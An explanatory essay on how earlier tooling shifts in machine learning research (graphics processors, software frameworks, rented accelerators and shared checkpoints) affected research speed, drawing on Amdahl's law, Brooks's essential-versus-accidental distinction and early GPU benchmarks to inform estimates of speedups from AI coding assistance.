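# Past tooling shifts in machine learning research and how much they sped up progress

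## The research loop and how its speed is measured

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Research in the field is mostly experimental. Someone has an idea for a better program, builds it, runs it and looks at the score. A tooling shift is the spread through a research field of a tool that sharply reduces the labour, time or money needed for one stage of an experiment. Machine learning has had four since about 2007. Graphics processors made experiments run faster, and software frameworks took over much of the coding. Rented machines let researchers run experiments without buying their own hardware, and public collections of trained models let them start from models that others had already trained.

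A fifth shift may now be under way. Language models write, edit, run and debug a growing share of research code (AI coding assistance), and many forecasts of AI progress depend on a guess about how much this speeds up research. The history of the four earlier tools can help check such guesses, but it needs careful interpretation because a tool can make one step of the work ten times faster while barely changing the pace of discovery.

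### One experiment from idea to result

Nearly all recent progress in the field has come from neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in 2012, had 60 million parameters. A network's architecture is how many layers of operations it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Training sets the parameters. The computer passes a batch of examples through the network, measures the error, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce it, makes those changes and repeats, often hundreds of thousands of times. Different groups compare their results using a benchmark, which is a fixed test with a score. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, served as the benchmark for image classifiers.

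The research loop is the repeated cycle of choosing an idea, coding it, running it and reading the result. Suppose that, after some reading and thought, a researcher in 2015 suspects that training is slow because the numbers passing between layers drift in scale, and proposes rescaling them to a common average and spread. She codes the new operation and its derivatives, adds it to an existing network, and fixes the bugs. She then trains the network with and without the change, several times over, since the best settings for one version may not suit the other. Last, she compares the results and decides whether the gain is real or luck, and the answer suggests the next idea. The idea in this example is batch normalisation, which Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, credit with a 14-fold cut in the arithmetic needed to train a network to the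 accuracy of Inception, a leading classifier of the time.

Each of the four tools acts at a different point in that story. A framework is a software library for defining, differentiating and running neural networks. It saves labour mainly through automatic differentiation, which computes exact derivatives from a program's own operations, so the researcher does not have to derive and code them by hand. That handwork is an accidental difficulty, meaning that it comes from the tools and not from the problem. An accelerator, a chip such as a graphics processor (GPU) that does many arithmetic operations in parallel, shortens the run, and renting one shortens the wait before the run can start. A checkpoint, the saved parameters of a trained model, lets a researcher skip the first and longest part of training, but it would have helped little here because the claim was about training from scratch.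 None of the four helps much with choosing an idea or judging what a result means.

The time each stage takes is harder to establish. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers, who described much the same loop. They called planning and forming hypotheses vital, but their descriptions suggest that these took little time and that coding and debugging took most of it, even for senior researchers. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single component of language models. Eight interviews without time records are weak evidence for any exact share, but the accounts were consistent about which stages took longer.

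Running experiments also causes delays. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named running time and the computation needed for large experiments as possible bottlenecks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that researchers wait a long time to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model. Large training runs also create work for staff, who watch for signs of failure and intervene during the run, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks, some of which, such as keeping a large cluster healthy, hardly existed when experiments ran on a single machine. The share of time each part of the loop takes changes with the tools and the scale, so a figure from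 2010 does not apply to 2026.

### When the four shifts happened

The chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, a toolkit for running general programs on its graphics processors, in 2007, but most of the field took notice only when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest five years later. Frameworks came in two waves. Synced's *A Brief History of Deep Learning Frameworks* dates Theano, Caffe and Chainer to around 2012 (though Theano had already been in academic use for some years) and the entry of large technology companies to 2015 and 2016. By Synced's count, TensorFlow and PyTorch accounted for more than 95% of use in research and production by 2019–2020. Rented accelerators and shared checkpoints are harder to date because both began as sidelines of something else.

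| Tooling shift | Early tools | Tools that spread it | Stage it mainly shortens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | CUDA, 2007 | AlexNet's success, 2012 | Running |
| Frameworks | Theano, late 2000s | TensorFlow, 2015; PyTorch, 2016 | Coding |
| Rented accelerators | Amazon's GPU servers, 2010 | Google's free Colab notebooks, 2017, and rented TPU chips, 2018 | The wait before running |
| Shared checkpoints | Caffe's Model Zoo, 2014 | Hugging Face's library of language models, 2018 | Running, and some coding |

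The effect of any one tool is hard to isolate because all four were spreading among the same people between 2015 and 2018.

### From task speedup to research speedup

The task speedup is how many times faster one stage of the work goes with a tool. The research speedup is how many times faster a team, or the whole field, produces findings once every stage is counted. A short formula links them. Let s be the share of a project's time that the stage took before the tool arrived, and k the task speedup. If the whole project took one unit of time, the untouched stages still take 1 − s and the improved stage now takes s/k. Dividing the old time by the new gives

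research speedup = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If a ten-week project includes four weeks of coding, s is 0.4. A tool that makes coding four times faster cuts those four weeks to one and leaves the other six unchanged, so the project takes seven weeks. The research speedup is 10/7, or about 1.4. Doubling coding speed again saves only another half week. Even instant coding would leave six weeks of other work, so the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − s), here about 1.7.

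The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about adding processors to a machine, and it is known as Amdahl's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work done with AI agents, where the part that needs fresh human thought corresponds to the part that extra processors can't speed up.

Several tools together can speed up a project by more than the product of their separate speedups. Suppose coding and running experiments each take 40% of a project, and one tool makes coding four times faster while another makes running ten times faster. Separately, they speed up the project by about 1.4 and 1.6 times, which multiply to 2.2. Together they speed it up by 2.9 times, because each tool shortens work that limited the other's effect. A small gain from the first tool in a sequence is therefore weak evidence about how much the whole sequence can speed up a project.

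The value of s also depends on whether time is measured in calendar hours or in hours of a researcher's attention. A network that trains over a weekend takes about sixty hours of calendar time and perhaps one hour of attention. A faster chip can greatly reduce the first figure but barely changes the second. Which one matters depends on whether the researcher has other work to do while waiting for the result.

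A larger problem with the formula is that it assumes a fixed project. In 1988 John Gustafson, another computer scientist, objected to Amdahl that people with more capacity tend to take on bigger jobs instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Recent figures on coding show how much this can matter. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that a typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. With s at 0.5 and code written eight times faster, the formula gives a speedup of 1.8. But Kwa points out that if every finding needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, because even a team with instant coding would complete only twice as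 many projects. Code output rose eightfold, so either researchers are putting more code into each finding or many of the extra lines are worth little.

Kwa's own estimate assumes that researchers can partly substitute code for other work, which makes a researcher faster by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. Wordier AI code could lower that to around 2, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Research as a whole speeds up less, because progress also depends on computation, which AI coding assistance does not supply. Using another analyst's rough weighting of labour against computation, Kwa puts the overall speedup at about 1.8. Colleagues at METR disagree with parts of this analysis. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, which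 the company presents as a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

A research speedup is an increase in the rate of findings, but nobody has a good way to count findings. A paper may contain one, several or none. Researchers who want a number usually measure something narrower called algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

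Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much computation newer architectures needed to match AlexNet's score on ImageNet, where its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images. They trained each architecture, mostly using example models that come with PyTorch, until it reached that score. They calculated each one's computation by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the operations per pass, so it needed 44 times less computation.

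A doubling time turns that factor into a rate. Forty-four is about five and a half doublings, since five doublings make 32 and six make 64. Spread over seven years, or 84 months, that is one doubling every 15 months or so, close to the 16 that Hernandez and Brown report. At their rate, the same result needed half as much computation every 16 months, which means the requirement fell by a factor of about 1.7 each year. A shorter doubling time means faster progress. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. On a chart whose vertical axis rises by equal factors, a constant doubling time is a straight line. If a tool lastingly raised the pace of algorithmic research, the line would become steeper from some identifiable date onwards, which is called a trend break.

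The measure depends partly on when the baseline model stopped training. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes over the training data. If training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have found a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one, but the doubling time would have risen only from about 15 months to about 17.

Better algorithms and more hardware multiply each other, and their product is effective compute: physical training computation times the gains from better algorithms. Between 2012 and 2018 the computation in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold, and Hernandez and Brown measured a 25-fold algorithmic gain over those years, which makes 7.5 million. (The term has other uses. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model, it stands for the research work that a stock of chips can do.)

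Measures of algorithmic progress leave out the direct effect of faster hardware, which matters for the history of tools. They count floating-point operations, and an operation is the same on any chip. A graphics processor that finishes a training run in a tenth of the time adds to effective compute as hardware, but it raises algorithmic progress only if quicker runs help someone find a better method sooner. Prices reflect both hardware and algorithms. Entrants to DAWNBench, a contest for cheap and fast training, cut the cost of reaching the accuracy of ResNet-50, a classifier from 2015, from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the operations needed for the same accuracy fell only about tenfold over four years. The contest figure also includes better chips, cheaper rental and fuller use of the hardware.

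The count also covers only the final, successful training run. If a framework halves the labour of the failed attempts before it, the count does not change until researchers find a better method sooner than they otherwise would have.

### Three ways a tool can raise progress

Suppose ten researchers share a machine on which a typical run takes eight days, and they replace it with one four times as fast. They can keep their experiments the same and get each result in two days, so each researcher completes the research loop faster. They can share the machine with thirty more researchers, so that forty people work at the old pace. Or they can make each experiment four times larger and still wait eight days. Progress may increase in all three cases, but individual researchers work faster only in the first. People usually have that case in mind when they cite past tools as precedents for AI coding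 assistance.

If researchers became faster, findings per person would rise while headcount and computation per experiment stayed the same. Records of working hours would help measure this, and Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies keep them and run randomised trials comparing work done with and without AI. Asking people how much faster they feel is a poor substitute. In a 2025 METR trial that Kwa cites, programmers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much.

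If faster progress came from more researchers instead, headcount would rise, many authors and institutions would be publishing in the field for the first time, and findings per person would stay flat or even fall. However, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) caution in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a company's staff numbers do not necessarily track its number of researchers.

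If researchers are using more computation per experiment, operations per run should rise while the length of a run in days stays about the same. Published models give at best a partial view of this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to final training runs, and that the other 90% went to experiments that never directly became a product.

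In practice, research staff and computation grow together. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. When both grow that fast, faster progress alone is almost no evidence that anyone's research loop got shorter. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, each limits the gains from the other, and a tool that saves only labour will help little. Managers from 2012 could not be expected to answer that question reliably now, so evidence about the older tools has to come from papers of the time, which recorded how long runs took, who the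 authors were and how much computation they used.

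## Accidental and essential difficulty in programming and in research

A tool can speed up only the part of the work it is used for. Programmers were debating the size of that part long before machine learning researchers were, and much of the debate goes back to *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986). Frederick Brooks had managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's main line of computers in the 1960s. He predicted that no single advance in technology or management would make programmers ten times more productive within a decade. His reasoning applies to any work in which people devise something and then have to get a machine to carry it out, including most machine learning research.

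### Brooks's argument

Brooks divides the difficulties of programming into two kinds. Essential difficulty belongs to the problem itself. Someone who writes a payroll program has to settle what counts as overtime and what happens when a worker changes jobs in the middle of a month, and no programming language removes those questions. Accidental difficulty comes from putting the answers into a form that a machine can run, such as deciding which memory location holds each number. Brooks took the word "accidental" from Aristotle and uses it to mean "incidental", not "by chance".

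He then argues that the essential part will stay hard. Large programs contain few repeated parts, so a bigger program has more distinct parts, and the number of ways they can interact grows faster than the program does. Programs also have to fit institutions and other systems that different people designed without a common plan. Users keep asking for changes, because software seems easier to change than a building. A program also has no natural shape in space. One diagram can show the order of its steps and another the flow of its data, but no single diagram shows how the whole program works.

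In Brooks's account, the large gains of the past all came from changes that removed accidental difficulties without altering what a program had to do. High-level languages such as Fortran let programmers write a formula instead of a list of machine instructions. Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from their own terminals. Under batch processing, the earlier method, programmers handed in a job and often waited hours for the printed output. Programming environments such as Unix supplied shared libraries and file formats, so one program could easily use another's output.

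The last premise is about how much accidental work is left. Brooks writes the time for a job as a sum over its parts, with each part's frequency multiplied by the time it takes once. Tools shrink only the accidental terms. By Amdahl's law, even a tool that removes all the accidental work cannot speed up the job by more than a factor of 1/(1 − a), where a is the accidental share of the total time.

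A tool that eliminates all accidental work gives a tenfold gain only if that work takes up 90% of the time (a = 0.9). A more realistic tool, which made accidental work twenty times faster, would need that work to take up about 95% of the time for the same gain. Brooks believed that thinking already took up most of a programmer's time in 1986, which puts a below one half and the maximum speedup below twofold.

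The same arithmetic explains why past success is a poor guide to future gains. If a program needs 100 hours of work, 20 of them essential, a new language that removes 70 of the 80 accidental hours makes the work 3.3 times faster. The work then takes 30 hours, only 10 of them accidental, so the next tool can speed it up by at most a factor of 1.5.

Brooks considered the candidates of his day, including object-oriented programming, expert systems and faster workstations, and doubted that any of them addressed nine tenths of the work. He dismissed speech recognition as a programming aid because the hard thing is "deciding what to say, not saying it". He still expected the innovations then under way to give a tenfold gain *together*, provided that people also worked on the essential part by buying finished software instead of writing it, trying out prototypes and training great designers.

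The arithmetic is beyond dispute. Everything turns on the value of a, which is a matter of fact.

### How much the old tools gained

Brooks wrote in 1986 that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. His earlier book, *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), contains some of the figures behind that belief. One comes from Multics, a time-sharing system built at MIT largely in the high-level language PL/I. Fernando Corbató, the project's leader, reported about 1,200 finished lines per programmer per year. Teams at Bell Labs who wrote in assembly language, where a line normally stands for one machine instruction, produced around 600 instructions a year for control programs and 2,200 for language translators. Corbató's figure falls between the two, but each line of PL/I did the work of three to five instructions. Brooks concluded that programmers finish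 about the same number of statements a year in any language, so their productivity rises in proportion to how much each statement does. W. M. Taliaffero's figures support this, at 2,400 statements a year in each of assembly language, Fortran and Cobol. But calculating Fortran's speedup from them also requires knowing how many instructions a typical Fortran statement replaces.

The table lists these claims and two more that Brooks collected for *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* (1995), a chapter in which he reconsidered his prediction.

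| Change | Claimed gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PL/I instead of assembly language | Up to 5 times | Corbató's output on one project, against other teams on other projects |
| High-level languages in general | 3 times | E. A. Nelson's handbook of programming costs, with wide variation |
| Interactive work instead of batch | At least 2 times | John Harr's figures for four programs at Bell Labs |
| Structured programming in Cobol | 3 times | Capers Jones's belief about equivalent programs ten years apart |
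| Workstations and software tools | 5 times | Ed Yourdon's impression |

This evidence is weak because no row compares the same people doing the same job with and without the tool. Only one of Harr's four programs was developed interactively. Each of its programmers wrote 8,000 instructions a year, compared with 4,000 for a batch program on the same type of computer, but the interactive program was also about four times as long.

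Differences between jobs can hide the effect of a tool or be mistaken for it. *The Mythical Man-Month* gives figures from a single Bell Labs project of 2,230 words of program per person-year for the compiler and 515 for the operational software. That fourfold gap, between teams with much the same tools, is nearly as large as the gain usually credited to high-level languages. Small programs distort comparisons even more. In an experiment by Harold Sackman and two colleagues, a programmer took about 178 hours to write and debug a program of some 3,200 words, a rate of 35,800 statements a year.

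Brooks's own numbers also seem to conflict. He put coding at about one sixth of a large project, so high-level languages could have raised output by a factor of at most 1.2 if they had sped up coding alone. A fivefold gain requires at least 80% of the work to have been accidental. Part of the explanation is that high-level languages reduce debugging. A programmer who never handles the machine's registers cannot misuse them, and the compiler, which translates the program for the machine, reports many of the remaining mistakes. Accidental work can therefore occur at every stage of a project, so the share of time spent on coding is a bad estimate of it. It is also possible that the fivefold figure is too high, and the evidence cannot rule that out.

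There are almost no direct measurements of a, the accidental share of the work. In 1995 Brooks put it at "about half or less" but said this was only his opinion. His notes mention a 1992 measurement by Robert Glass and Sue Conger, who found that writing a program's requirements was about 80% intellectual and 20% clerical work. He knew of no attempt to measure the whole job.

### The 1995 reconsideration and Luu's reply

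Nine years into the decade his prediction covered, Brooks saw no reason to change his position. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* he wrote that the products heavily promoted in 1986 and 1987 had not had the effects claimed for them. The consultant Tom DeMarco told him that he hadn't seen organisations achieve a tenfold gain even from all the new methods combined, and Brooks accepted that his hopes for the combination had been, if anything, too high. He conceded that not all conceptual complexity is inevitable, because much of it comes from a program's own data structures and algorithms, and programmers who build from larger ready-made pieces avoid whole layers of it. He also observed that nobody had ever told him the accidental share was as high as nine tenths.

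Dan Luu, a programmer who had also worked on hardware, argues in *Against essential and accidental complexity* that far more than nine tenths of the difficulty in his own daily work is accidental, and that tools since 1986 have brought gains that Brooks had ruled out. One of his examples is Windows 2000, which Microsoft built with a team of 5,000 people, including 1,400 developers. Their version control system, the software that records and combines everyone's changes, could not support separate branches of the 30-million-line program. People copied the whole program and merged the copies by hand, and the entire team could add at most 100 changes on a good day. Luu thinks that better version control, better testing and faster machines could easily have made such a team ten times faster. He estimates that automatically building and testing every change, instead of building weekly, at least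 doubles productivity on large projects.

His other main example is a query he ran around 2020 to measure how efficiently his company's software used its machines. It took roughly a year of processor time, but a cluster finished it in minutes. He estimates that the same query in 1986 would have needed about ten Cray-2 supercomputers, and by one account only 27 were ever made. He doubts that the essential part was even 1% of the complexity he faced. If his time was divided in the same way, the maximum possible speedup was more than 100-fold, compared with twofold from Brooks's figures.

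These are one man's estimates, and nobody timed the 1986 versions of his jobs, but his central argument doesn't depend on them. Nobody in 1986 would have thought of running that query, so nobody counted the accidental work that made it impractical. Brooks could estimate a only for jobs that were bearable with the tools of 1986.

Estimates of a speedup can differ widely depending on whether they measure the work people did with the old tools or the work they do with the new ones. Suppose that an old kind of job takes 10 hours with old tools and 6 with new ones, while a new kind takes 1,000 hours with old tools and 10 with new ones. People with old tools do only the old kind, so the speedup on their work is 10/6, or about 1.7. People with new tools do equal numbers of both, so the speedup on their work is 1,010/16, or about 63. The larger figure exaggerates the benefit, since nobody had thought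 the new job worth 1,000 hours. The smaller one leaves out everything that people started doing because it now took less time. Economists meet the same problem when they compare living costs across decades in which people bought different things. Gustafson raised a similar objection to Amdahl's law, which assumes a fixed problem size even though people run larger problems when they have more processors.

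Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. Luu's examples do not refute this, because they involve several tools over several decades. Luu replies that nobody can say where one improvement ends and the next begins, and that if it takes two of them to reach a factor of ten, people will use both. His examples are strong evidence against the broader claim that all tools together could no longer double a programmer's output.

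### Sorting the work of research

*The complexity of user experience* (Kleppmann, 2012) describes a strict definition by Ben Moseley and Peter Marks, who count as accidental any complexity that the user's problem does not require, including whatever programmers add only to make a program fast. In research, the question that an experiment is meant to answer can take the place of the user's problem. Work is then essential if it would remain even when any experiment, once correctly described, ran instantly and without error. Researchers would no longer need to derive gradients by hand, but they would still have to choose which idea to test and decide which result would count against it.

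Plenty of other work would disappear too. For *NSML* (2017), Sung, Kim and colleagues gathered complaints over a year from an online group of more than 25,000 deep learning researchers and developers. TensorFlow and PyTorch had already made models easier to write, but researchers still had to find free GPUs, copy data to each server, log in to each machine to collect results, and record every setting by hand so they could repeat a run. A cluster could have enough idle GPUs in total but be unable to train ResNet-152, a very deep image classifier, because no single server had eight free. Sung and colleagues write that such tasks often take up a large part of researchers' time. They give no timings, and their evidence that their own software helps is comments from testers at Naver, the company that built it.

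Some tasks are harder to classify as accidental or essential, such as debugging a training run that fails silently. An ordinary program with a mistake in it often stops or prints something absurd, but a neural network may go on learning, because training adjusts its other parameters to work around the fault. Suppose a researcher adds a new kind of layer and the network scores 71%, where the old one scored 73%. The idea may be bad, or a term in her code may have the wrong sign, in which case she has not tested the idea. In 1995, Brooks counted fixing a flaw as essential work if the flaw is in the concept and accidental if it is in the code, but she cannot apply that rule until she has found the flaw. To find it, she has to list possible causes and devise checks that would tell them apart, which is the same reasoning she would use on any surprising result. A tool that prevents the mistake,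 as automatic differentiation does for wrongly derived gradients, saves her the whole search, whereas faster code editing saves only the few minutes that the repair takes.

Tuning hyperparameters also mixes accidental and essential difficulty. Hyperparameters are settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. Five settings with four possible values each make 1,024 combinations, which would take one chip about 43 days at an hour per run. Keeping track of the runs is accidental difficulty. A program can also choose and launch them, which replaces the researcher's labour with computation. But the researcher still has to decide how much tuning the older method should get for the comparison to be fair, since a new method that gets a hundred attempts may beat a rival that gets five only because it was tuned more.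 Research sometimes reduces the need for tuning. Batch normalisation, for example, made networks less sensitive to the learning rate and to the starting values of their parameters.

Waiting for a run to finish fits neither category well, because the researcher isn't doing anything difficult. Brooks classed slow turnaround as accidental because programmers who wait for hours forget what they were thinking. He had seen this on OS/360, where ten test runs within a six-hour block achieved far more than ten runs spaced three hours apart. He expected no further gain once a computer responded within about a tenth of a second. In a training run, however, the computation is the experiment itself, and nobody can say how much of it the research question requires. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold reduction implies that about 98% of the arithmetic in AlexNet's training was unnecessary for its accuracy, but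 in 2012 nobody knew how to do without it. Finding out took years of research, and a better programming tool would not have revealed it directly. It is clearer to count running time separately, as an amount of computation.

### Whether the boundary moves

In 1992 the computer scientist David Harel tested Brooks's distinction by imagining the same essay written in 1952. He argued that programmers then struggled even with small programs, and that an essay calling their struggles essential would soon have looked foolish. Brooks answered in *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* that nobody in 1952 could have thought accidental difficulties a minor part of the work. That is a fair defence of the essay, but the argument then depends on people judging correctly how much of the difficulty in their own time is accidental. They may misjudge it, since Luu has met programmers in this century who consider assembly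 language about as productive as any other.

People misjudge what they need in much the same way. *How does software development relate to reality?* (2020) retells a story from the programmer Dan North about a project on which printing was a core requirement. The users wanted printouts so that they could type the figures into another system, and they were astonished to learn that the data could go there directly. The essay's conclusion that the distinction between essential and accidental seems artificial goes further than the story supports. Typing the figures was an accidental difficulty, and someone still had to discover what the users were trying to do.

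The boundary between accidental and essential work also depends on how a tool is packaged. Brooks held that ready-made software could reduce essential work but that programming languages could reduce only accidental work. Luu points out that the same text-matching code saves a programmer the same effort whether it comes in a separate library or as part of a language.

New research tools can create accidental work as well as remove it. The chores that Sung and colleagues list multiplied as researchers trained larger models and ran many experiments at once. So a field can remove a lot of accidental work and still have plenty left ten years later, contrary to what the example of the 100-hour program suggests.

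Better tools can also reduce work that looked essential. Brooks recommended building prototypes and growing programs in small working steps because people find out what they want by trying things. He reported that his students could grow far more complex programs in four months than they could build from a finished plan. Quick experiments help researchers in the same way. A researcher whose runs take a week has to choose carefully which idea to test, but if a run takes ten minutes, she can try a dozen doubtful ideas in an afternoon and keep whichever works. Faster runs therefore replace some of the work of choosing between ideas, even before AI coding assistants make any of those choices.

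The ceiling 1/(1 − a) therefore holds for a fixed list of jobs and is much less informative about a field over ten years. Time records from before a tool arrives are likely to understate how much time it can save. A researcher who avoids every architecture with laborious derivatives spends few hours deriving them, so judging by her records, automatic differentiation would save her little time.

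## Graphics processors: faster runs or more computation?

Of the four older tools, graphics processors affected running time most directly. In 2009 and 2010, researchers reported that an ordinary gaming card trained various models between 5 and 73 times faster than a standard processor. Judging by the published record, researchers seem to have used most of this speedup to train larger networks, although it could have cut weeks of waiting to hours.

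### Why training suits a graphics processor

An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a few fast and versatile cores. Much of the chip stores recently used data and works out which instruction comes next. This helps with programs whose steps vary and depend on one another. A graphics processor devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic. Nvidia's GTX 280, a card from 2008, had 240 small cores to do the same operation on many numbers at once. Video games need this because every pixel on the screen needs much the same calculation. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey of the field, credits the huge and competitive games market with driving down the price of the hardware.

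Training a neural network is similar work. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by parameters and adds up the results. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications per example, all independent of one another. The training steps, however, must run in order, since each one starts from the parameters the previous one produced. When the work was spread over many ordinary computers, they had to exchange results after every small step, which limited the speedup. A graphics processor divides up the arithmetic within a step.

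The slow part is moving data to and from the card. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) found that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, of which arithmetic took only 0.5%. To limit these transfers, they kept all of a network's parameters on the card throughout training and loaded the examples in large batches.

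Programming the card was the other obstacle. Before CUDA was released in 2007, a programmer had to rewrite a calculation as a series of drawing operations. A few groups trained networks this way in 2005 and 2006, but *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes the code as hard to write and debug, and the speedups as modest. CUDA let people program the card in a language much like C, which many researchers already knew. It removed a coding difficulty that came from the tools and not from the calculation itself, while the faster runs came from hardware already on sale.

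### The early measurements and their baselines

Raina and colleagues compared a GTX 280 graphics card with a dual-core processor running a highly optimised mathematics library. They trained single layers of a deep belief network, a network that learns patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. The card was 13 times faster for a layer with 0.6 million parameters and 73 times faster for one with 45 million, where training on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of a day and a half.

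Reported speedups depend heavily on the baseline. The 73-fold speedup would have been 130-fold against a single core of the same processor. Cireşan and colleagues, who used the same model of card to train networks that read handwritten digits, reported a 40-fold speedup over a standard processor. They also noted that vector instructions, which let a core do several multiplications at once, could make processor code up to four times faster. If their baseline code lacked these instructions, the speedup over code that used them might be as little as tenfold. A follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), reported a speedup of more than 50-fold.

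| Source | What the card trained | Speedup | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | Fully connected layer, 0.6 million parameters | 13 | Dual-core processor, optimised library |
| Raina and colleagues | Fully connected layer, 45 million parameters | 73 | Same |
| Raina and colleagues | Layer whose units each see one patch of an image | 9–10 | Same |
| Raina and colleagues | Sparse coding, which builds each input from a few stored patterns | 5–15 | Dual-core processor, Matlab code |
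| Cireşan and colleagues | Digit classifiers, 1.3 to 12 million parameters | 40 | "Standard microprocessors" |

The speedup grows with the size of the network, because large tables of numbers keep all the cores busy. Researchers who kept training small networks therefore gained much less from the card than those who moved to large ones. The card took 29 minutes to put a million examples through the 45-million-parameter layer. Judging by its times for smaller layers, the CPU could have put the same examples through a layer of roughly 2.4 million parameters in that time. Published networks were about that size, and the four earlier ones that Raina and colleagues list had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters.

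### Spending a fifty-fold speedup

Suppose a project needs ten consecutive five-day training runs and 30 days of other work, for a total of 80 days. On a chip 50 times faster, the runs take one day in total and the project takes 31 days, a research speedup of 2.6. The researcher could instead keep the runs at five days and use 50 times as much computation in each, training a network with about seven times as many parameters on about seven times as many examples. The project would still take 80 days, but she would learn how a much larger network behaves.

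She could also make each run ten times larger and wait one day for it. The project would then take 40 days, so she would work twice as fast as before instead of 2.6 times as fast. Once runs take up only a small part of a project, a researcher can make them larger while barely delaying it.

Early users of graphics processors mostly settled on runs of several days. The five digit classifiers that Cireşan and colleagues trained took between 23 and 115 hours each. The largest had the lowest error rate, 0.35% against a previous record of 0.39%. Training it on a conventional processor would have taken about six months. AlexNet took five to six days on two cards. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the main limits on the network's size were the cards' memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate.

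An experiment at Google and its sequel at Stanford show both uses of the speedup. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. A year later, in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) trained networks of that size in a couple of days on three machines with four graphics cards each. The run was hardly shorter, but it needed far less equipment, which mainly affects who can afford such research. They then trained a network with 11 billion parameters on 16 machines, again in a few days.

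Broader data also suggest that researchers used graphics processors for more computation, not only for faster runs. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training computation of 123 notable systems published since 1952. Before 2010, it doubled about every 21 months, or grew about 1.5-fold a year, roughly in line with the general improvement of computer chips. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every 6 months, or grew more than fourfold a year. The difference is larger than the uncertainty in the two doubling times (17 to 29 months before 2010, 4 to 9 months after). If researchers had used graphics processors only to finish the same experiments sooner, training computation would have stayed on the old trend.

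Some researchers' loops may still have become shorter. Sevilla and colleagues count only the final training run of each system, and they chose systems that were famous or set records. With a graphics card, Cireşan and colleagues could get a network below 1% error in under two hours, compared with about three days on a CPU. We know from published models that large experiments grew, but nobody recorded how many small ones people ran or how much sooner they learned from them.

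### Chips, software and money

A single switch to faster hardware cannot explain twelve years of rapid growth. A fifty-fold gain is between five and six doublings. If researchers had spent all of it on larger runs, and other hardware had kept improving at the old rate, the gain would have sustained the new pace for about 44 months, from 2010 until late 2013. Higher spending was an important source of the later growth. From late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, companies trained systems with 10 to 100 times more computation than expected from the existing trend. Sevilla and colleagues cite a rough estimate of $35 million for the cost of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero.

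Software can also increase the amount of computation by keeping chips busier. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run achieves. In 2019 Nvidia's Megatron-LM, a system for training large language models, reached 30% utilisation on a single chip and 23% when training was spread over 512 chips. Google reported 46% for its PaLM model on about 6,000 chips in 2022. In 2024 Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 chips, and ByteDance reached 55% on about 12,000 with its MegaScale system.

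From Megatron-LM's 512-chip run to Llama 3.1, the number of chips grew about 32-fold and the peak rate of each chip about eightfold, while utilisation less than doubled. Most of the extra arithmetic per second therefore came from buying more and better chips. The small change in utilisation understates the software work, because larger clusters spend more time passing data around and engineers had to keep improving their code just to stay at the same percentage. Utilisation also leaves out algorithmic progress.

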